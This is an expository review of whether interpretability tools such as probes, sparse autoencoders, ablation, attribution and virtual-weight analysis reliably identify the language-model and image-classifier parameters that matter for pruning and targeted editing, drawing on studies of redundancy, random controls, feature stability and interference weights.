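# Whether interpretability methods can identify the parameters that matter for pruning and targeted editing

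## What it means for a parameter to matter

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. They report, for example, that certain neurons respond to one human language, or that a certain direction in a model's internal state governs whether it refuses a request. Much of this work is motivated by the hope that engineers who knew what each part does could delete the parts a task does not require and get a smaller, cheaper model. They could also change one part alone to correct a wrong fact or remove a dangerous skill without retraining the whole model. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey listing more than 200 papers, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) organise the field into two steps, finding the responsible part and then intervening on it. They concede that the field has no standard test of whether a method has found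 the right part.

### Weights, activations and the parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It does this using weights, also called parameters, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate results for a particular input. Pruning and editing change weights, but most interpretability methods study activations, so the hard part is often using findings about activations to identify which weights to change.

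Nearly all current language models are transformers, and interpretability researchers mostly describe them using the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the initial representation and everything the earlier layers have added. An attention head moves information from one token's stream to another's, which is how a name at the start of a sentence can affect a prediction at the end. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each token's stream separately and consists of thousands of neurons.

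A neuron has input weights k, which determine when it becomes active, and output weights v, which determine what it adds to the residual stream. If the stream is x, the neuron's activation is s = σ(k·x), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and its contribution is s times v. (Many recent models add a further set of gating weights.) Setting v to zero therefore removes the neuron's contribution permanently. A direction in the residual stream has no weights of its own. Many heads and neurons may add to it, and many others may take input from it. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

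### How researchers single out a part

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. For example, a researcher might record activations on true and false sentences and train the probe to tell the two apart. If the probe is linear, it gives a direction in activation space that separates the two classes. A probe shows only a correlation between activations and labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) warns that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

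A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network trained without labels to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁, where x̂ is the reconstruction, a is the list of coefficients on the directions, and λ sets how strongly the penalty pushes those coefficients towards zero. Each direction is called a feature, and people or language models label it by looking at the text on which its coefficient is high. Researchers use SAEs to separate concepts that are crowded together in the model's activations. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things.

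An SAE's weights are separate from the model's. Its features describe the inputs and outputs of the model's mechanisms, as Sharkey and colleagues put it, while the model's own weights implement those mechanisms. The description is also lossy. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4's activations were replaced with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE, and the model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

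In ablation, the experimenter goes beyond observing the model by removing a unit or replacing its value, then runs the model again and measures how much the output or the loss (the prediction error that training minimises) changes. The replacement may be zero, the unit's average over a dataset, or its value on some other input (activation patching). Causal tracing, a well-known way to look for stored facts, belongs to this family. Ablation works on weights as well as activations, though interpretability studies mostly apply it to activations.

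Ablating every part of a large model takes a lot of computation, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. This estimation, called attribution, usually relies on the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a part's value changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the part's value estimates how much the output would drop if that value were set to zero. The method works for both activations and weights and takes little computation, but it assumes the gradient stays constant as the value goes to zero, so the estimate can be far off when the gradient changes.

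A circuit is a set of parts, with the connections between them, that together carry out a task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes the usual search, which starts at the output, patches each incoming connection to find which ones matter, then repeats this on the parts those connections come from. The parts are typically heads, MLP layers or SAE features, so a circuit too is mostly a claim about activations. A connection depends on the output weights of one part multiplied by the input weights of another, so deleting a single parameter would rarely remove it.

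Engineers can act on what they find in several ways. Pruning permanently sets weights to zero or removes whole units, usually to save memory and time. Editing changes weights so that one chosen output changes and others do not, for instance to update the name of a company's chief executive. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer holds or produces chosen information. Fine-tuning continues training on new data, for all the weights or only some. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices that together have far fewer entries than W. Steering leaves the weights alone and changes activations while the model runs, typically by adding a multiple of some direction to the residual stream.

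### Six properties and the argument that joins them

When someone calls a part of a model important, they may have any of these in mind:

1. Readable: an observer can recover a recognisable property of the input from the part's activation.
2. Needed: the model does worse when the part is missing.
3. Storing: the information resides in these weights. This is hard to check unless the experimenter put it there.
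4. Editable: changing the part changes the chosen output and leaves other outputs alone.
5. Trainable alone: training this part, with everything else frozen, teaches the new behaviour about as well as training the whole model.
6. Controlling: adjusting the part changes the intended behaviour predictably and little else, which makes it a control handle.

A part of a model that matters in one sense often does not matter in another. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe that told two tasks apart scored 100% at all 32 layers because the tasks used different words, so its scores were no help in choosing a layer. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) planted made-up facts in known parts of a model and located them very reliably, but the storage site was the better site for unlearning in only 17 of 36 cases, about the rate expected by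 chance. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) found that units whose output translates into a nameable word were, if anything, worse places to make a contained edit.

The practical hope runs the properties together. Written out, the argument from finding a part to changing it has at least these premises:

1. This part represents X, in the sense that an observer can read X from it.
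2. The model uses this part when its behaviour depends on X.
3. No other part does the same job.
4. The weights behind this part are where the model's knowledge of X, or its skill at X, resides.
5. Changing those weights changes X and little else.
6. No other change of similar size and cost works better.

A successful probe supports only the first premise of the argument that changing this part is the best way to change X. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) takes one of the unsupported assumptions, that a direction good for reading a property is also good for writing it, and treats it as a hypothesis to test.

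In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Observation, the lowest rung, shows that a concept is decodable. Intervention, the next rung, shows that changing a part of the model changes its behaviour on average across the tested prompts. The top rung concerns what would have happened on one input if the part had been different, and they place claims of necessity there. Even a successful intervention doesn't establish what the model represents, because adding a direction may change behaviour through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own.

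They also had language models grade 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, with some human checking. Between 47% and 54% of the claims used wording that a reader could take to mean more than the method shows, such as "encodes" when the result establishes only "is decodable". They say explicitly that this does not show the findings are wrong.

### A three-unit example

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how far the premises can separate. The input x is 0 or 1. Three units copy it, so h1 = h2 = h3 = x, and the output is

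y = min(1, h1 + h2 + w3·h3), with w3 = 0.

When x is 0, y is 0. When x is 1 the sum is 2, and the cap brings it down to 1. The network therefore reproduces its input. Here is what several changes do to it when x is 1:

| Change | Sum before the cap | y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Set h1 to zero | 1 | 1 |
| Set h2 to zero | 1 | 1 |
| Set h3 to zero | 2 | 1 |
| Set h1 and h2 to zero | 0 | 0 |
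| Set w3 to −2 | 0 | 0 |

A probe can read x perfectly from each of the three units, including h3, which has no effect on the output. Ablating any one unit leaves the output unchanged, which suggests that none of them is needed. Pruning all three on that basis would break the network, which can lose only h3 and one of the other two. For editing, however, w3 matters, because changing this weight on the idle unit can switch the output off. After that edit h3 matters too, since removing it brings y back to 1.

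Gradients fail here too. When x is 1, the sum is above the cap, so a slight change to any unit or weight leaves y unchanged and every gradient is zero. When x is 0, some units have nonzero gradients, but the units themselves are all zero, so gradient times value is still zero. The gradient on w3 is zero in both cases, so ordinary training of w3 alone would never change it, even though a person can edit it to −2 by hand. Integrated gradients, a refinement that averages the gradient as the units rise together from 0 to 1, does work here. It gives h1 and h2 half the credit each and h3 none.

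The choice of replacement value also matters. Suppose x is 1 half the time, so each unit averages 0.5. Setting h1 to its average leaves y at 1 when x is 1 but raises y from 0 to 0.5 when x is 0, an effect that zero ablation misses. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes the same point for attention heads by measuring how the "dose" differs between zeros and dataset averages.

Philosophers call this situation overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at once. The bottle would still break if only one of them threw. Mueller recommends ablating sets of units as well as single ones, and also injecting activations where they are absent. Injection works on the toy network. When x is 0, setting h1 or h2 to 1 turns the output on, while setting h3 to 1 does nothing. However, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024),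 in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that restoring one part at a time finds both inputs when either suffices, but misses them when the behaviour requires both. Removing one part at a time finds both inputs when the behaviour requires both, but misses them when either suffices.

Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, an early language model, predicts "Mary". Three attention heads help write that name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three changes the model's margin for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

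They also prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a unit that does nothing, so no score based only on those measurements of the intact model can distinguish the two. Their method ablates each head twice, first with the three primary heads present and then with them removed, and ranks heads by how much larger the effect is the second time. It scores 0.941 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution score from the intact model.

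Redundancy varies from model to model. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) covers cases where removing a group of heads flipped a vision-language model's answer. In Qwen-VL 7B, no single head could flip the answer in 85.5% of those cases. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

The toy network exaggerates the problem because its cap completely hides the effect of removing a single unit. Backups in real models usually make up for only part of the loss (about 70% in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite), and removing one head in Qwen-VL still measurably weakened the answer. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated fully simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. In practice, single ablation is therefore more likely to rank a needed part too low than to miss it entirely, which is still a problem when the ranking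 decides what to delete.

### Random controls and simple baselines

The edit to w3 also shows why a successful change is poor evidence about location. Lowering the weight on h1 from 1 to −1, a change of the same size, also reduces y to 0, as does the same change to the weight on h2. An experimenter who edited only w3 would report success, and would have to try another weight at random to discover that the choice of weight made no difference.

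That second trial is a random control, which applies the same intervention to an equal number of randomly chosen parts. The control must also match in strength, because a larger disturbance has a larger effect wherever it is applied. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which edits small pieces of weight matrices, therefore divides its measure of how narrowly an edit affects its target by the same measure for a random edit, so a ratio of 1 means no better than chance. *Prune to Probe* (2026) is stricter. It excludes any case in which matched random interventions change the output substantially, even if intervening on the chosen part changes it much more, on the grounds that the model is sensitive to disturbance in general in such cases.

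Gong and colleagues ran a demanding version of this comparison. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 closest to the real three in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. Removing those sets exposed the backups with a score of only 0.40, no better than chance. Without this comparison, a general reaction to damage could have explained the 0.941.

A different control randomises the network itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using the standard analysis of the time, found apparent signs of social perception. The paper reports a similar test on BERT, an older language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. A probe on 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted better than chance whether the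 review was positive, presumably because even a random network passes along some information about which words are present. The paper also collects earlier reports of plausible-looking SAE features, attributions and circuits in untrained networks. A finding that appears equally strongly in a random network cannot be about anything the model learned. The paper acknowledges that this test is a low bar, and passing it does not show that the chosen part was a better target than its neighbours.

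Parameters that outperform randomly chosen ones may still not be worth finding if a simpler method works as well, which is why a simple baseline is needed. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), in which an AI agent prunes and edits a small language model, compares the agent's style edits with edits to random columns of the same layers, edits to the agent's own columns in a random direction, and a plain written instruction that leaves the weights unchanged. It compares the agent's pruning with pruning based on standard scores. On an emotions task, the standard procedure got as many attempts at tuning its settings as the agent did. On a differential equations task, it got no such tuning, and the paper acknowledges that this comparison cannot isolate what the agent's planning added.

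*Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) compares fine-tuning its selected parameters with fine-tuning all of them and with fine-tuning a random selection of the same size. Only the comparison with the random selection tests whether it matters which parameters are trained. If a method beats full fine-tuning but only ties with random selection, then training fewer parameters helps, whichever ones they are.

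## Whether parts that are easy to interpret are the important ones

Between 2018 and 2020, before sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came into wide use, researchers studying image classifiers mostly found that how easy a neuron is to interpret is a poor guide to how important it is. For example, deleting a neuron that is active for pictures of cats and little else may not make the network worse at recognising cats. If interpretability were a reliable guide, engineers could decide what to keep in a network by checking which units they understand. The evidence is more mixed for SAE features and the connections between them.

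### Class-selective units, 2018 to 2020

The early studies borrowed a narrow measure of readability from neuroscience. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, scored each unit by how strongly it preferred one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its mean activation on all other classes. The index runs from 0, for a unit with the same average on every class, to 1, for a unit that is active for only one class. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8.

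The index undervalues some informative units. A unit that is fully active on five of ten classes and silent on the other five separates the two halves perfectly, yet it scores only 0.38. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with mutual information, which also counts information about several classes, and got similar results.

They studied three networks: a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. In the digit network, a unit was a single neuron. In the other two, it was a feature map, the grid of activations that one convolutional filter produces. They ablated one unit at a time by holding its activation at zero, without changing the weights, and measured how much worse the network did on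 test images. They chose zero because holding feature maps at their average did more damage.

A unit's selectivity predicted very little about how much damage its removal would do. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage from ablation was 0.095, and many highly selective units could be removed with almost no effect. In the ImageNet network, removing selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to do less damage.

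Depth alone could produce a negative correlation like that. Selectivity rises towards the output, while ablations do more damage near the input, so pooling all the layers would make selective units look less important even if selectivity and importance were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues computed the correlation layer by layer, they found that early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship. Later layers, which hold the most selective units, showed no relationship.

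Some units still matter more than others. Earlier pruning research had found that the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights (its L1 norm), a much cruder measure, predicts fairly well how much damage removing the filter does. Selectivity was uncorrelated with this norm in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated with it in the CIFAR-10 network. A review from the same year, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), discussed what predicts a unit's importance if selectivity does not, and named the L1 norm as one of the best signals known.

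### Studies that found the opposite

Morcos and colleagues tested selectivity for whole classes and warned that selectivity for simpler features might behave differently. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) reports that in some cases it did, based on an experiment with filters that respond to edges at a particular angle. In shallow layers, ablating these orientation-selective filters hurt classification more than ablating unselective filters did. Ablating filters in deep layers had little overall effect.

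Results from language networks conflict. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to predict linguistic properties from the neurons of translation and language models, and ranked each neuron by the weight the classifier gave it. Removing high-ranked neurons did more damage than removing low-ranked ones. But when Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed a well-known "sentiment neuron", which tracked whether a text was positive or negative, the network could still detect sentiment about as well as before.

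Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counted as damage. Almost every image contains edges, so losing an edge filter can hurt performance on all of them. A cat detector helps with one class in ten, or one in a thousand, so losing it barely changes overall accuracy even if the network can no longer recognise cats. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2018 when they ablated class-selective units. Accuracy fell for particular classes, though not always the class the unit preferred, but gains on other classes often left the total unchanged. In the image classifier AlexNet, ablating the ten neurons in one layer that were most informative about a class cut the probability of detecting that class by more than 40% on average.

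The right measure of a unit's importance depends on the purpose. Overall accuracy is enough for pruning a network that only has to work about as well on average. Changing how the network handles cats requires looking at each unit's effect on the results for cats, and a unit that looks useless when judged by overall accuracy may be a good candidate for that edit.

### Redundancy and single ablations

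Redundancy can also bias a comparison between readable and unreadable units. If a network had twenty near-copies of its cat detector and only one unit for some nameless mixture of textures, ablating units one at a time would rank the texture unit above every cat detector, because the remaining copies would make up for each one removed. The cat detectors as a group might still matter far more.

Removing units cumulatively reduces the problem. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* confirmed the 2018 finding for single units, but its cumulative ablations suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial. Morcos and colleagues had also run cumulative ablations, but they removed units in random order to test whether networks that memorise their training data depend more on individual units (they do). Those runs therefore don't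 show whether selective units matter more as a group.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided ablation altogether by changing how selective the units became during training. They trained image classifiers with an extra term in the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The output layer was exempt, since its units must each favour one class. They trained 20 copies of the network at each setting. Penalising selectivity had these effects:

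| Network and data | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | no detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 2.5 | no detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 20 | fell by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | divided by 5 | fell by 0.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | divided by 10 | fell by about 1% |

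Rewarding selectivity lowered the accuracy of ResNet18 at every strength they tried, down to about 25% at the strongest.

A network might satisfy the penalty by spreading each class preference over a combination of units, where the index would not detect it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the linear combinations of units with the highest selectivity. Even these became less selective as the penalty grew, although they hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. So the penalty seems to have removed much of the selectivity, rather than just moving it into combinations of units.

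The experiment is good evidence that an image classifier can work well without class-selective units. It does not show which units to keep in a network already trained in the ordinary way, because that network may well rely on any selective units it learned. Pruning and editing nearly always start from such a network, so ablation is still the relevant test for them, provided it covers groups of units as well as single ones.

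In a position paper from the same year, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos described a better version of that test. If neurons selective for curves are necessary, then ablating them should reduce accuracy on round objects, and ablating the more selective ones should reduce it more. The experimenter should then ablate a direction that also represents curves but is spread across many neurons. If that does more damage, the network relies more on the distributed direction than on individual neurons. In 2020 researchers had few systematic ways to find such directions, but they can now use SAEs.

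### Whether SAE features recur

An SAE feature may reflect the model or only the training run that produced the SAE. A simple check is to retrain the SAE from a different random initialization and look for the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared two SAEs trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The SAEs had about 33,000 features each and were trained on the same data in the same order, but with different starting weights. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is its direction in activation space. They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximise total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave the same partner, both with a cosine similarity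 of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

The SAEs shared only 42% of their features. For a larger SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a given SAE still appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the features that the two SAEs did not share were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict quite accurately from that description where the feature would be active (a score of 0.865 out of 1). Its closest match in the other SAE responded to short fragments inside longer words. Features that recurred in more SAEs had better descriptions on average, but features with good descriptions did not always recur.

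In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the recurring features are also the important ones. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest coefficients for each token (here 64) and sets the rest to zero. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

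They then removed features from the SAE's reconstruction, fed the result back into GPT-2 and measured its next-token loss. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the experiment removed four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fairer. Removing the stable features still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Stable features also reach higher activations, which may explain part of the gap.

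Here the features that were easier to interpret also tended to be the more important ones. Stable features received better descriptions, and perfect description scores were 4.5 times as common among them. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

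But the association does not hold in an untrained network. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, yet descriptions of the remaining features could still score highly. Checking whether features recur across runs therefore reveals a failure that description scores do not detect.

The unstable features differed from run to run but lay in much the same lower-dimensional region of activation space each time, so they were not pure noise. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe a plane about equally well, and each run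 produced a different one. Where this happens in a real model, it makes more sense to ablate or edit the plane than any single feature in it.

Instability also depends on how the SAE is built and trained. SAEs with the older L1 penalty had almost no unstable features in the same GPT-2 layer (0.3% in one setting), but they reconstructed activations less accurately. In TopK SAEs, the unstable share fell with longer training and levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

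The amount of training data matters more for features than for overall performance. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens' worth of activations from Gemma-2-2B, and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. The reconstructions of the smaller runs preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as those of the full run. Their features were often different:

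| Tokens | Features shared with the full run (BatchTopK) | Features shared with the full run (L1 penalty) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

One feature in an SAE trained on 5 million tokens responded to medical words, especially those about cancer. Its best match in the SAE from the full training run responded to mathematical expressions and code. The two SAEs work about equally well for the model as a whole, so an SAE's good reconstruction is little reason to trust any particular feature in it.

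### Whether a feature covers its concept

Labelling a feature by the text that activates it doesn't account for relevant text that fails to activate it. A feature labelled "harmful requests" might be active only on harmful requests but inactive on half of them. Ablating it would then leave much of the model's handling of harmful requests intact, and someone might wrongly conclude that the concept does not matter.

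Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature activates on text similar to passages that activate it. For each feature, they collected 15 passages on which it was active and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of new passages that activate it. They didn't give GPT-4.1-mini a description of the feature, because a vague one could produce passages that shouldn't activate it.

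In an SAE with about a million features trained on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had description scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages GPT-4.1-mini wrote as imitations, and 23 responded to at most a fifth. Human judges who did not know where each passage came from rated 79% of the passages that the features missed as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of actual examples. Poor imitations therefore explain little of the features' failure to respond.

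Eighty-two out of 1,347 is only 6%, which suggests that serious gaps are uncommon among readable features. The true rate is probably higher, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that needed a long context to activate. These two filters removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs. Sensitivity also declined as SAEs grew, from an average of 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause is absorption, in which a broad feature such as "math" does not activate because a narrower one such as "algebra" is already active. Anyone who wants to ablate or edit a concept in a large SAE may therefore have to find several related features.

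### False discoveries

With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will appear to track any given property by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied a statistical method designed for this problem to Pythia-70M, using film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

The method creates a "knockoff" of each feature, an artificial variable with the same correlations as the original but no additional information about the labels. A classifier then predicts sentiment from the real features and the knockoffs together. For each feature j, the test statistic is W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|, the size of the classifier's coefficient on the feature minus the size of its coefficient on the knockoff. For a useless feature, W_j is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative values estimates how many large positive values are due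 to chance. Enkhbayar set the threshold for W_j so that, on average, at most 10% of the selected features should be false discoveries. Of the 512 most active features, 129 passed.

The test does not support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. A feature for French text or legal citations would fail a sentiment test and could still be essential to the model. The method also limits false positives but not false negatives, so it can miss real sentiment features, especially when several carry the same information. Its guarantee on false positives assumes a good model of how the features are distributed, but Enkhbayar used a bell-curve approximation for activations that are often zero.

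Passing the test is also weak evidence that a feature is important. The test compares features with the sentence labels and never intervenes on Pythia, so it can only show association. It is useful for narrowing the list of candidates before ablation.

### Connections between readable parts

Even with a perfect set of features, researchers would still need to determine which connections between them matter. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which is small enough to measure how individual connections affect the loss.

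The model's own weights are hard to interpret because they all act through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, which thousands of tokens and features share. Turner and colleagues therefore rewrote the model in terms of parts with recognisable meanings: the 4,096 tokens in its vocabulary, the 1,024 positions in its context window, and 4,096 features from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. A virtual weight is the strength of the direct connection between two of these parts. For example, if e is the vector that the token "IN" adds to the residual stream and u is the vector used to compute the score of a possible next token, the virtual weight from "IN" to that token is the dot product e·u.

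Writing out every connection separately takes about 331 million virtual weights:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
| --- | --- |
| Current token or position to next-token score | 21.0 million |
| Current token or position to feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature to next-token score | 16.8 million |
| Token or position to next-token score, through one of four attention heads | 83.9 million |
| Token or position to feature, through one of four attention heads | 83.9 million |
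| Pairs of tokens or positions that determine where the heads attend | 104.9 million |

The expanded version, together with a correction for the transcoder's errors, reproduces the original model's output exactly. But training had only 2.9 million numbers to adjust, so it could not set all 331 million independently. Strengthening one useful connection also changes others that share the same dimensions. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

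### Effectiveness and helpfulness

They measure each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad:

effectiveness(w) = ½ E[Var_p(a)] = ½ E[aᵀFa], where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here a is the amount the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, p is the probability the model gives each token, and E is an average over text. Var_p(a) is the variance of a when tokens are weighted by their probability. It is zero when the weight adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The result approximates how much removing the weight changes the model's predictions, measured as KL divergence in nats, the same unit as the loss.

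For a weight that affects the score of just one token j, the formula reduces to

effectiveness(w) = ½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

where s is the activation of the part at the other end. A large weight therefore has little effect if its target is always implausible when its source is active. With s = 1, a weight of 2 towards a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0002. A weight of 0.5 towards a token with probability 0.5 has an effectiveness of about 0.03, over 150 times as much.

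Helpfulness is the average change in the loss when the weight is ablated. The weight was helping if the loss rises and doing harm if it falls. This is the more direct measure of importance, but a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so measuring its overall effect takes a lot of text. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens to estimate helpfulness for random samples of weights.

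### A large weight that only does harm

Their main example is the model's prediction of "E", the last token of ACETYLCHOLINE (a neurotransmitter), after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the next-token scores is for the lower-case token "utions", not for "E" or any other plausible ending. In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN".

Ablating a weight w towards token j changes the loss by ln(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) whenever the next token is not j. This change is always negative for a positive weight. In this data "utions" never follows "IN", so the positive weight from "IN" to "utions" raises the loss every time "IN" appears. The increase is small because other paths through the model already make "utions" very improbable. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness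 instead of size moves "utions" far down the list and puts "E" second, behind "T".

A feature's largest weights sometimes show what it does and sometimes mislead. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights are for the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Another responds mostly to the ends of French words, yet its largest weights are for tokens in Arabic script. A third is active on line breaks in computer code, and reading only its largest weights would give a completely wrong account of its mechanism. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but they hardly matter because a second set of position inputs, arriving through attention, almost cancels them. The inputs that matter most are negative weights from spaces and tabs, which keep the feature off when the current token is not a line break.

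### How many connections the model needs

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Removing the bottom 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats per token, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. For comparison, the full model's loss is 3.38 nats per token, and uniform guessing would give a loss of 8.32. Removing the smallest weights first, instead of the least effective, raised the loss far more at every level of pruning.

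The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In each of the six kinds of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as the most effective harmful one. Among less effective weights, helpful and harmful ones could not be distinguished by their effectiveness. This makes sense, since training tends to correct a harmful weight strongly when it has a large effect on the output and only weakly when it has almost none.

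Removing interference did not leave the small, readable set of meaningful connections that the researchers had hoped for. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, which extrapolates to nearly 160 million across the whole model. Many of those estimates are too close to zero to trust, but the statistically clear cases alone still amount to tens of millions of helpful weights, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original model.

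A less strict count keeps only enough weights to preserve most of the total benefit. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, account for 90% of the summed helpfulness. Keeping 99% takes 13.6%, or about 45 million. These figures add up effects measured one weight at a time, so they have the same weakness as single ablation. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better way of scoring weights would not make the model much sparser, and that researchers need to choose better parts to connect. For instance, some of the transcoder's features still respond to several unrelated things, and the attention heads probably do too.

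### How far size, readability and effect agree

The weights from "IN" show why size is a poor guide here. Their median size is about a third of the largest, and effectiveness depends on the square of the size, so size alone would make the largest weight about nine times as effective as the median one. In fact, the maximum effectiveness is about 10,000 times the median. Nearly all of that difference must come from the other factor in the formula, how plausible the target is when the source is active, which can't be seen by looking at the weight.

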